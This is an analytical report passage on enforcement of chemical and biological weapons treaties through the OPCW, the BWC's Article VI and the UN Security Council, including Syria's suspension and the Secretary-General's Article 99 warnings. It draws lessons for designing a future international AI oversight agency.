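Lavrov had the stronger case on whether sanctions would be automatic. Even France's Laurent Fabius, Kerry's political ally, said that the Security Council would judge Syria's conduct and impose measures "if necessary". Argentina's Héctor Timerman put it most precisely when he said that only the Security Council could meet, assess the noncompliance and choose the response. Kerry was right that Syria's obligations were binding, because Article 25 of the UN Charter covers the Security Council's decisions whether or not they mention Chapter VII. Paragraph 21 probably had to be vague to win a unanimous vote.

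### The veto of February 2017

By the autumn of 2014, a joint OPCW-UN mission had overseen the elimination of Syria's declared weapons, but the attacks continued. In 2016 the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had created to identify perpetrators, found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks with toxic chemicals in 2014 and 2015. That finding met the condition in paragraph 21.

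On 28 February 2017, France, the United Kingdom and the United States put to the vote a resolution that would have frozen the assets of named Syrian officials and companies and banned the supply of helicopters to the government. Nine members voted for it, China, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. The resolution had enough votes to pass, but China and Russia vetoed it.

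Both vetoing states had voted for paragraph 21 in 2013, but they could block the measures it promised simply by voting no, without repealing it or showing that Syria had complied. Five weeks after their vetoes, on 4 April 2017, Syrian forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, recounts that when the investigators attributed that attack to the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The Security Council never imposed the promised measures.

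### Suspension without the Security Council

The OPCW's members then took over part of the work. In June 2018 the Conference, meeting in special session, told the secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syrian jets had dropped bombs filled with sarin in two of the attacks, and a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital in the other. The attacks affected at least 106 people.

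Part of the evidence was that the sarin had the same distinctive chemical signature as samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible. That is well short of Lavrov's 100 per cent, but investigators can seldom be certain when the suspected state refuses to admit them. If a treaty required certainty, a state could protect itself by refusing access.

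On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks;
- declare any other chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve the gaps in its original declaration.

The vote was 29 in favor, one more than the 28 required, and 3 against, with 9 abstentions, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Arab News' *Syria condemned at toxic arms watchdog over sarin attacks* (2020). In the Security Council, the Russian and Chinese votes would have been vetoes.

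The Executive Council also decided in advance that if the Director-General reported that Syria had failed, it would recommend that the Conference act against Syria under Article XII at its next session. He had 100 days to report. Paragraph 21 had also been a promise about the future, but this one specified the official who would judge compliance, the date and the next step, so the Executive Council did not need to vote again on whether Syria had complied. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, reported on 14 October that Syria had completed none of the measures.

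The United Nations' *Letters, 16 July 2020, from the Secretary-General* (2020) sent the July decision to the General Assembly and the Security Council a week after its adoption. The United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete* covers the Security Council's discussion of the case that December. Russia's delegate said that Western governments were using the OPCW to support their accusations against Syria. Germany's delegate complained that there had been little progress despite 86 progress reports, and the British delegate counted at least seven established uses of chemical weapons by the Syrian government since 2013.

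On 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that 87 states voted in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstaining. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have failed, because 87 is only 64 per cent of 136, short of the required two-thirds.

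The Conference sent copies of its decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but it relied on the paragraph of Article XII about suspension and did not cite the one about cases of "particular gravity". Few cases could be graver than a member's repeated use of nerve gas. Still, the omission probably did no harm, because the Security Council had been receiving monthly reports on Syria for more than seven years and a formal referral would have added little to what it knew.

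Russia objected that the investigators had exceeded their mandate and that the real aim was regime change. China had already called in the Security Council for the OPCW to return to decisions by consensus. That appeal has some merit, because the treaty directs the Conference to seek consensus where possible, and Trapp had warned in 2019 that members were increasingly voting according to political allegiance. But Syria was a voting member of the Conference, so a strict consensus rule would have let it block its own suspension.

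The suspension did not make Syria comply. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it "largely symbolic". In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended collective measures, including curbs on exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, but the government still did not give up its hidden weapons. OPCW members were still able to impose penalties over the opposition of two permanent members of the Security Council. Suspension from an AI agency could put more pressure on a government if membership brought something it needed, such as access to advanced chips.

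### Lifting the penalty after Assad

Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites, handed over documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The following month Syria added facilities, materials and munitions that the old government had left out of its original declaration, which the secretariat had for years refused to call complete.

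The terms of the 2021 suspension then became a problem, because the Conference had made the return of Syria's rights conditional on a report from the Director-General that Syria had completed every measure demanded in July 2020. By Abdulghany's count, 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved at the end of June 2026. A government that was helping the inspectors would have remained under a penalty imposed on its predecessor, partly because the predecessor had hidden so much.

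In November 2025, the Conference authorised the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights in light of "any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Executive Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. Syria must still account for the remaining weapons and admit inspectors. The Conference could have avoided the 2025 workaround if, when it suspended Syria's rights in 2021, it had reserved a power to lift the suspension early for a government that cooperates.

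## Complaints by states under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no agency like the OPCW. It has no inspectors to discover a breach and no governing body to rule on one. An accusation reaches the Security Council only if a government files a complaint there under Article VI.

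Russia became the first state to invoke Article VI in October 2022, 47 years after the Convention entered into force. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories.

### What Articles V and VI require

Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises under the treaty. Their periodic review conferences later added a formal consultative meeting, which any party can request. The meeting works by consensus, so either the accuser or the accused can block a conclusion.

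The first paragraph of Article VI allows a party that "finds" that another "is acting in breach" to lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. Under the second paragraph, all parties undertake to cooperate with any investigation that the Council "may initiate", and the Council "shall inform" them of the results.

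Zanders (2023) points out in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention confronting false allegations and disinformation* that Article VI requires the accusing state to be certain but leaves the Council free to do nothing. The negotiators at first planned a companion resolution that would have committed the Council to act on complaints and ruled out the veto, but they dropped it. The duty to inform the parties does not bind the Council either.

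The parties have never agreed on how strong the evidence must be, who should investigate or what access investigators should have. A party does not have to consult under Article V before complaining under Article VI. If the Council fails to resolve the complaint, the treaty provides no way to bring it back to the parties.

Cuba requested the first consultative meeting in 1997. It blamed an outbreak of a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, on an American aircraft that had flown over the island. The parties met that August, and in December the British chair reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed. The United States opposed Cuba's request for an investigation, but Cuba did not take the complaint to the Security Council.

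### The Russian complaint of 2022

Since the 1990s, the United States has paid for work in former Soviet republics to secure dangerous pathogens and improve public health laboratories. Russia took part in such programmes for years before it came to oppose them. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, it said that captured documents showed a weapons programme, and it raised the charge at three Security Council meetings by the end of May.

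On 13 June Russia sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were barely legible and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving better copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a consultative meeting.

Eighty-nine parties attended the meeting, which opened in Geneva on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), they met in private, heard Russia's questions and the Ukrainian and American replies, and reached no consensus on the outcome. Zanders recounts that Russia kept raising new issues without giving Ukraine and the United States notice. On the day the meeting resumed, the Russian delegation was already looking for co-sponsors for a statement deploring the result. Seven other governments eventually joined the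 statement.

Russia lodged its complaint with the Council on 24 October. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* reports that the dossier was 309 pages long and included everything Russia had presented at press conferences and earlier Council sessions.

Three days later, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, set out the case. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, he said that the Pentagon had funded 30 laboratories in Ukraine, and that an institute in Odesa held more cholera and anthrax samples than peaceful work was likely to need in a country without mass outbreaks. He claimed that research on how migratory birds and bats spread disease was a study of ways to deliver a weapon. He also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes.

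The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that her country had no biological weapons programme. She said that the laboratories were Ukraine's own and that public health laboratories routinely study migratory animals to track the diseases they carry. Birds and bats would also make poor weapons, because they cross borders freely and would threaten Ukraine as much as anyone. Ukraine's delegate said that her country had never developed or stored biological weapons, and that Russia had not answered repeated questions about what had happened to samples from laboratories in the areas it occupied.

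A senior UN disarmament official, Adedeji Ebo, told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. His statement was therefore weak evidence of Ukraine's innocence, and Russia dismissed it for that reason. Russia's own documents weakened its case more. Many of them had been freely available online for years, according to Zanders. Norway studied the dossier and concluded that it pointed to legitimate peaceful cooperation.

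### The vote of 2 November 2022

Russia had attached a draft resolution to its complaint. Under the draft, a commission of all fifteen Council members would investigate and report by 30 November, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). The commission would have included Russia and one of the states it accused, the United States, but not Ukraine. Some members asked for a precise mandate and structure because the first investigation under Article VI would set a precedent, but Russia put the text to the vote unchanged, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

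China and Russia voted for the draft; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it; and all ten elected members abstained. The draft fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the three negative votes did not count as vetoes. It would have failed even if the United States had abstained as a party to the dispute.

The Council president announced that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". Zanders also infers from this wording that the Council treated the matter as procedural, in which case no permanent member could have vetoed the commission. But the same wording would apply to any draft with fewer than nine votes, procedural or substantive, and Zanders reports that the lawyers of at least one permanent member considered the matter substantive. The drafters of an AI treaty should not count on avoiding a veto of an investigation by having the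 vote treated as procedural.

Zanders reports that the ten elected members agreed beforehand to abstain so as to avoid showing divisions. In its Department of Foreign Affairs' *Explanation of Vote* (2022), Ireland upheld every party's right to complain under Article VI but found no credible evidence for this complaint. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), Mexico argued that the lack of a precedent was no reason to reject the request. It objected to the evidence, to a schedule that left 28 days to set up a commission, investigate and report, and to Russia's seat on a body that would judge Russia's own accusation. Norway abstained to protect future complaints made in good faith.

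The speakers also proposed standards of evidence that the treaty lacks. Mexico wanted "credible evidence", Norway "probable cause", and Ghana "a compelling prima facie case", meaning one strong enough to need an answer. These statements explained individual votes and bind no one. Some such test is reasonable, but the BWC has no agency to make inquiries, so before any investigation a government would have to gather much of the evidence that the investigation is meant to find. A state with a well-founded suspicion but no access to the site could easily fail the test.

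The Trench proposes barring complaints that rest on evidence another formal body has already found inconclusive or insufficient. This would have stopped Russia from reusing its dossier. But it would also help a real violator, which could block consensus at a consultative meeting so that it ended inconclusively, then argue that the evidence was no longer admissible before the Security Council.

### Compliance talks up to 2026

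Five days after the vote, Russia proposed in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022) that a group of government experts write procedures for Article VI investigations. Council members had asked Russia to put much the same procedural detail in the draft. The group would have worked by consensus. The paper also treated the Council as the only body that may start an investigation of a breach. On that reading, any permanent member could veto an inquiry into itself.

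At the review conference that December, other countries blocked Russia's wording on Articles V and VI, and Russia refused to let the final document mention the outcomes in Geneva and New York. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that the conference dropped its usual article-by-article review of the treaty because members could not agree on the contents. A working group on strengthening the treaty took up compliance instead. In August 2023 Russia also submitted its questions about the Ukrainian laboratories to that group, and said that a party could start Article V proceedings as often as it liked.

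The BWC Working Group must adopt its conclusions by consensus, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The parties would then consider them at the next review conference, due in 2027, or at an earlier special conference. The group was still meeting in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General Guterres warned it by video that AI could dramatically increase the biological threat (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel. This broader scope would suit the threat better, but it would also give states more to disagree about in a group that needs consensus.

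### State complaint and agency referral compared

| | State complaint | Agency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence | The accuser's own sources, which it may not want to reveal | Inspections and declarations, plus whatever governments share |
| Impartiality | The accuser is a party to the quarrel | Inspectors gather the facts, but governments vote on them |
| Cost of a false accusation | Article VI sets no penalty | Inspectors can test a claim before governments vote |
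| Exposure of the accuser | One government stands alone | A majority shares the responsibility |
| Speed | Days | Days to more than a year |

A government may learn of an undeclared laboratory or data centre long before any inspector does. It could give the information to an agency in confidence rather than reveal its sources to the Security Council, and inspectors could then look for evidence that they can publish.

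Russia lost the vote in 2022 but was still free to repeat the charge. Ukraine and the United States had to answer a growing list of allegations, and several developing countries worried that the accusations would discredit ordinary health cooperation, which the treaty encourages. Inspectors with a right of access could have given Ukraine a way to clear itself without relying on other governments to believe it.

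Complaints may be so rare partly because they leave the complaining state exposed. By the end of 2022, only Cuba and Russia had requested a consultative meeting, and only Russia had used Article VI. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could veto any measure against itself, but a small country that accuses a great power has no veto.

Complaints by states are faster. The Council voted nine days after Russia lodged its complaint, whereas the IAEA's Board waited fifteen months after its 2025 finding before it reported Iran. But the Council did not establish any facts in those nine days, and an AI agency would still need time to do that. The nine-day figure also comes from the only complaint so far, which the Council rejected. Russia brought that complaint on poor evidence after invading Ukraine, so it is a weak guide to how the Council would treat a well-documented complaint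 against a state without a veto.

### A complaint that opens an inquiry

A treaty can combine the two methods by letting a state's complaint start an agency investigation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with challenge inspections under Article IX. The member requesting an inspection must supply the information behind its concern but does not have to prove a breach. The Director-General chooses the inspectors and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.

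The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them through the perimeter. It can negotiate how much they see inside the site, under rules known as managed access, and shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The Executive Council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. After the inspection, the Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

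In principle, this procedure fixes most of the weaknesses of Article VI. The accuser contributes its intelligence, neutral inspectors check it within days, and a state that makes a false accusation takes some risk. If the BWC had contained such a procedure in 2022, the Council could have had an inspection report instead of a dossier compiled by one side. Inspectors would still have struggled in a war zone, where Russia had controlled some of the laboratories for months and could have tampered with the evidence. Russia might well have rejected their findings, but other governments would have had better evidence than national statements.

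The procedure is untested, because no OPCW member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. The accuser must still make the request in its own name and faces embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this deterrent by also letting the secretariat open an inquiry based on a member's confidential information, after checking it against other evidence. The secretariat would then bear the risk of a mistaken inspection, and it would need enough independence to refuse a powerful member whose information was poor.

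## Warnings sent to the Council by an international official

An international official could also warn the Security Council directly, without a government making the accusation or a governing body voting on it. The UN Secretary-General has had this power since 1945. The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW have no such general power, but the Council has given them a similar one for particular countries.

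### Article 99 of the Charter

Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The Secretary-General can do this even if no state has broken a treaty, and states cannot vote to stop the warning. A Secretary-General could therefore warn the Council about a dangerous AI project in a country that had never joined an AI agreement, or in a permanent member of the Council.

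Rule 3 of the Council's rules requires its president to call a meeting when the Secretary-General acts under Article 99 (Sievers and Daws, 2026, *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*). The members could in principle still refuse to adopt the agenda once they meet.

Counts of how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99 range from four to more than a hundred, depending on whether they include informal warnings. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts four formal and explicit invocations, the last two in 1989 and 2023. Four may be too many, because Javier Pérez de Cuéllar did not name the article in his 1989 letter and said only later that he had invoked it. The table covers the main cases that Sievers and Daws discuss, some of which they consider doubtful.

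| Year | Secretary-General and crisis | Did he name Article 99? | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Lie, Korea | Three months later, in the General Assembly | Was already meeting at the request of the United States |
| 1960 | Hammarskjöld, Congo | At the meeting | Met the same day |
| 1961 | Hammarskjöld, Tunisia | At the meeting | Was already meeting at Tunisia's request |
| 1971 | Thant, East Pakistan | In December, when he published his July warning | Met in December, after war had broken out |
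| 1974 | Waldheim, Cyprus | No | Met the same day; Cyprus had also asked |
| 1976 | Waldheim, Lebanon | No | Held no formal meeting on Lebanon that year |
| 1979 | Waldheim, US hostages in Iran | No, but he used its language | Met two days later |
| 1980 | Waldheim, Iran–Iraq war | No, but he used its language | Met three days later, at the request of Mexico and Norway |
| 1987 | Pérez de Cuéllar, Iran–Iraq war | No | Unanimously ordered a ceasefire that July |
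| 1989 | Pérez de Cuéllar, Lebanon | Later that year | Met the same day |
| 2017 | Guterres, Myanmar | He said he had not formally invoked it | Had discussed the crisis in private days earlier |
| 2023 | Guterres, Gaza | In the letter itself | Met two days later; the United States vetoed a ceasefire |

Waldheim's 1976 letter on Lebanon was unpublished. The New York Times suggested at the time that he had avoided naming Article 99 because Arab governments did not want the Council involved, and naming it would have obliged the Council to meet.

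Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon never formally invoked Article 99. They raised their concerns in reports, briefings and private lunches, and in 2002 Annan's spokesman said that a phone call now served the same purpose as a formal letter. Such informal contact is probably enough for a war the Council is already following. It would be less useful for a new kind of danger that some members would rather not discuss, because a phone call does not oblige the Council to meet.

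### The Gaza letter of December 2023

Guterres wrote to the Council on 6 December 2023, eight weeks into the war in Gaza. He warned of a humanitarian catastrophe and appealed for a ceasefire. UN Geneva's *Gaza* (2023) called Article 99 his "most powerful tool", and his spokesman said he hoped using it would put more pressure on the Council.

Guterres wanted the Council to act on the war in Gaza, which it already knew about. It had discussed the Middle East in private two days before his letter, and had already voted on seven draft resolutions about the war and adopted one. The United Arab Emirates had begun drafting a ceasefire resolution before the letter and circulated the text after it. On 8 December thirteen members voted for the resolution, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it.

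Four days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. Sievers and Daws report that a strikingly large number of states praised Guterres's letter in the Assembly's meetings on the veto. The Council did not demand a ceasefire until March 2024, when the United States abstained. The letter may have hastened the December vote, but it did not change the American position. If an official warned the Council about an AI project in a permanent member, that member could also veto any action.

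### Can the head of an agency go to the Council alone?

An IAEA Director General who notified the Council against the Board's wishes would have only a weak legal case. He could claim to speak for "the Agency", since the Statute gives the Board the task of reporting noncompliance but says "the Agency" must notify the Council of other questions within the Council's competence. The 1957 agreement with the UN, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), also refers to "the Agency". However, the Board appoints the Director General, and the Statute puts him under the Board's authority and control. The agreement also lets him attend Council meetings only at the Council's invitation.

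When the OPCW's secretariat has doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned, it must take them to the Executive Council. Under the OPCW's agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly approved in *Resolution 55/283* (2001), the Director-General reports to the Security Council "as duly mandated by the Executive Council". The Director-General needs the same mandate, as well as an invitation, to address the Security Council in person.

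The Security Council can ask for more, as it did in 2013 when it asked the Director-General to report Syrian noncompliance. The Executive Council stated in its decision on Syria that the arrangement was extraordinary and set no precedent.

After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council made a similar request about Iran. According to the UN, it asked the IAEA's Director General to report to the Board and the Council in parallel, at any time, if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a problem directly affected Iran's commitments. This threshold is much lower than a finding of noncompliance, and he could meet it without a vote. In December 2015 the Board asked him for parallel reports too, in a resolution to implement the deal, so he had permission from both bodies. His routine reports also went to both, including those of February and May 2018 (UN, 2018).

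Even an official who wants to warn the Council may not be allowed to brief it. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, on the companion website to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, explains that under Rule 39 the Council invites people whom it considers competent to brief it. In October 2020 Russia, which held the presidency, proposed José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, as a speaker at a meeting on Syria. The United Kingdom objected that he had left the organisation in 2002 and had nothing relevant to add. The proposal failed, with three votes in favour, six against and six abstentions. Members would find it harder to turn away a serving agency head, but if any member objected, the invitation would still need nine votes.

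### The duty to report in Resolution 1441

The Council went furthest on Iraq. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted unanimously, found Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Hans Blix, who headed the Council's own inspection commission for Iraq (UNMOVIC), and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA were to lead the renewed inspections. Paragraph 11 directed them to "report immediately to the Council" any Iraqi interference with inspections and any failure to meet the disarmament obligations. Paragraph 12 committed the Council to meet as soon as it received such a report.

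The drafters chose their verbs carefully elsewhere in the resolution. To restart inspections, the Council "instructs" UNMOVIC, which it had created, but only "requests" the IAEA, which has its own treaty and Board. In paragraph 11, however, it "directs" both officials, so ElBaradei had a duty to report to the Council that did not depend on the IAEA's Board.

Of the two triggers, obstruction takes much less judgement to establish than a failure to disarm. Inspectors know at once when guards have kept them out of a building, and the resolution listed their rights in enough detail to make most obstruction obvious. It let them enter any site, including presidential palaces, interview people in private, and freeze movement around a site while they searched it. A gap in a declaration, by contrast, may be deliberate or may reflect poor records.

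The resolution was less clear about what would follow a report. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach and would be reported to the Council "for assessment". Governments could therefore argue over whether the breach existed already or only once the Council had assessed it, and a duty to report quickly could not settle that disagreement. Blix and ElBaradei briefed the Council repeatedly in early 2003, but its members drew opposite conclusions, and in March the United States and its allies invaded Iraq without a further Council decision.

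An AI treaty could copy the duty on the officials, including the trigger for obstruction, but not the Council's promise to meet. The nearest substitute would be for the agency's head to inform the Secretary-General, who could then decide whether to invoke Article 99, which would oblige the Council's president to call a meeting.

### The WHO's independent alarm

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to raise a worldwide alarm by declaring an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern". The outbreak must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. Before deciding, the Director-General must consider information from the affected state, the scientific evidence and the advice of a committee of outside experts.

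The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether to declare an emergency after taking advice from a committee of experts, and governments have no vote. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although his committee had split nine to six against it.

Declaring a health emergency allows the WHO Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which do not bind states. The International Health Regulations do not require the Director-General to report the emergency to the Security Council. In September 2014, six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, the Council found that the outbreak threatened international peace, but it acted on its members' own initiative. Governments may let one official decide when to declare a health emergency largely because the declaration has so few automatic consequences. They would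 probably want more control over an AI warning designed to lead to sanctions.

Nor does independence guarantee speed. The WHO declared the Ebola emergency more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak.

### Speed against exposure

An official can act much faster than a governing body. The Council met on the day Hammarskjöld wrote to it about the Congo. The head of an AI agency would need longer to gather evidence from inside a data centre, but a duty to report would at least remove delays like the one between the IAEA Board's finding on Iran and its report to the Council.

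The official would not need a majority of the members to send a warning. But one person's politics could then replace those of the members, and an official who opposed a finding, as ElBaradei did over Iran in 2005, could keep a case from the Council.

Officials who offend a great power can also lose their jobs. The Soviet Union vetoed Lie's reappointment in 1950 after he backed the Council's action in Korea, so the General Assembly extended his term instead. The Soviet Union later demanded Hammarskjöld's resignation over the Congo. OPCW members voted Bustani out in 2002 at the urging of the United States, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Any permanent member can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, so an incumbent who hopes for a second term has reason to avoid offending them. Waldheim sent his discreet letter on Lebanon in a year when he was seeking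 a second term. A non-renewable term would remove some of this pressure.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, was in a similarly awkward position in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026) pictures him among the candidates at a UN town hall in July. Russia and China, which opposed the Board's report on Iran that September, could both veto his candidacy. Any choice would have looked like campaigning if the decision had been his alone, but the Board had made it, so he could say he was carrying out its instructions.

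A duty to report whenever a specified event occurs offers an official some of the same protection. An official who must report every refusal of access does not have to justify raising one case and not another. Sievers and Daws note that a Secretary-General who invokes Article 99 risks a charge of double standards, and that some people were uneasy that Guterres had used it for Gaza and not for the war in Sudan.

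A state might deny inspectors access after a public warning. Iraq ended all cooperation with inspectors in 1998, and the Council could order it to readmit them in 2002 because the Council was acting under Chapter VII. An AI agency could rely only on its treaty, so its head might not voice a suspicion for fear of losing the inspections that could confirm it. If obstruction itself triggers a report, though, expelling the inspectors would also bring the state's case to the Council.

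The risk of error is the strongest reason to keep some other check on an official's warnings. A governing body can ask for better evidence before it reports a state, but governments will remember an official's public accusation even if it is withdrawn. An inspector might mistake a permitted computing job for a banned training run, and rival states might respond before anyone had corrected the error. An official can say with some confidence that a state has locked inspectors out, but it is harder to judge whether the state has secretly trained a forbidden model. For accusations of secret training, the WHO's practice of consulting outside experts first would be worth copying, even if it delayed the warning by a few days.

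### The candidates of 2026

In public dialogues in April and June 2026, questioners asked each of the six candidates then running for Secretary-General how they might be more active in the post, including by using Article 99. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, linked AI to the office's powers more directly than most diplomats do. She told AFP in September that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She also said that the Secretary-General has the authority to step in when the Council is paralysed, but she did not name Article 99 and was speaking about the Council's paralysis in general.

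A new Secretary-General would have no AI inspectors, but could use the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI as technical grounds for a warning. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe building on the panel's preliminary report as a key task for the new Secretary-General.

Guterres has so far used the informal route. According to Xinhua, he said in the Council's open debate on 24 November that connecting AI to nuclear command and control could lead to catastrophe. By 4 December the Council had not agreed on which of eight candidates should succeed him, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

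## Relationship agreements between the United Nations and treaty agencies

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO's preparatory commission are not UN organs, so each has signed a relationship agreement with the UN. The agreement sets out how the agency's reports reach the Security Council and what the Council can ask of the agency in return.

### Why the founding treaty is not enough

The members of the OPCW agreed in the Chemical Weapons Convention that grave cases would go to the Security Council. But the UN is not a party to the Convention, so the Convention could not oblige it to circulate the OPCW's reports or tell the OPCW about new resolutions. The UN took on such duties only when it signed a separate agreement with the OPCW.

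Specialised agencies, such as the WHO, have a different relationship with the UN. Article 57 of the UN Charter describes them as bodies that governments set up by treaty, with wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN organ of 54 elected states, negotiates agreements with them, which the General Assembly must approve. ECOSOC may also coordinate their work through consultation and recommendations, but it cannot order sanctions or the use of force.

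The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO are not specialised agencies. The UN-IAEA agreement refers to the specialised agencies throughout as a separate group. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957) records that a committee advising the Secretary-General on atomic energy negotiated the agreement for the UN. The IAEA reports directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The International Criminal Court also has an agreement with the UN outside Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, which cover the specialised agencies. An AI agency that reports breaches would fit better alongside the IAEA than among the specialised agencies, because its most serious reports would concern peace and security.

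The UN recognises the IAEA as "autonomous" and the OPCW as "independent, autonomous", so the Secretary-General cannot give orders to their inspectors. The negotiators of the IAEA's 1957 agreement also disagreed about how to divide responsibilities between the agency and the UN. Their draft made the IAEA "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They deleted "primarily" and recorded in an exchange of letters that the agency would have "the leading position". An AI agency's responsibilities would probably be disputed in the same way, since the UN already has a scientific panel and an intergovernmental forum on AI.

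Negotiating an agreement can take months or years. The General Assembly authorised talks with the IAEA's preparatory commission in January 1957, and the agreement was in force by November, less than four months after the agency came into being. The OPCW began work in 1997 but did not sign its agreement until October 2000. In the meantime it could still have sent the Council a case, but how the UN handled it would have depended on the UN's goodwill. The UN and the OPCW applied their agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, and an AI agency could arrange the same with the UN.

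### The three agreements compared

The table compares the UN's agreement with the IAEA to its agreements with the OPCW and the CTBTO's preparatory commission. The OPCW agreement is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization* (2001), and the preparatory commission's agreement is annexed to the General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship* (2000).

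| | UN-IAEA (1957) | UN-OPCW (signed 2000) | UN-CTBTO Preparatory Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Council | Must report noncompliance under Article XII.C and notify the Council of questions within its competence (Art. III) | Must bring grave cases to the Council and the General Assembly through the Secretary-General (Art. II.2) | May report on its activities through the Secretary-General; no clause on noncompliance (Art. IV.1) |
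| Information and assistance on request | Must supply what the Council requires to maintain or restore peace (Art. IX) | Must supply it to the Council or the General Assembly, within its competence and the Convention (Art. II.3) | Must supply it to "the United Nations", within its competence and the treaty (Art. II.3) |
| Head's right to address the Council | By invitation (Art. VII.2) | By invitation, with a mandate from the Executive Council (Art. V.2) | By invitation (Art. III.2) |
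| Proposing agenda items | Through the Secretary-General, who "shall" pass them on (Art. VIII.2) | The same (Art. VI.2) | The same (Art. VI.2) |
| Confidential information | May withhold it, except under Art. IX (Art. II) | May withhold it, subject to Art. II.1 and II.3; both sides must protect it (Art. XIII) | May withhold it, subject to Art. II.1 and II.3; the UN must keep it confidential (Arts. II.3, XIII) |
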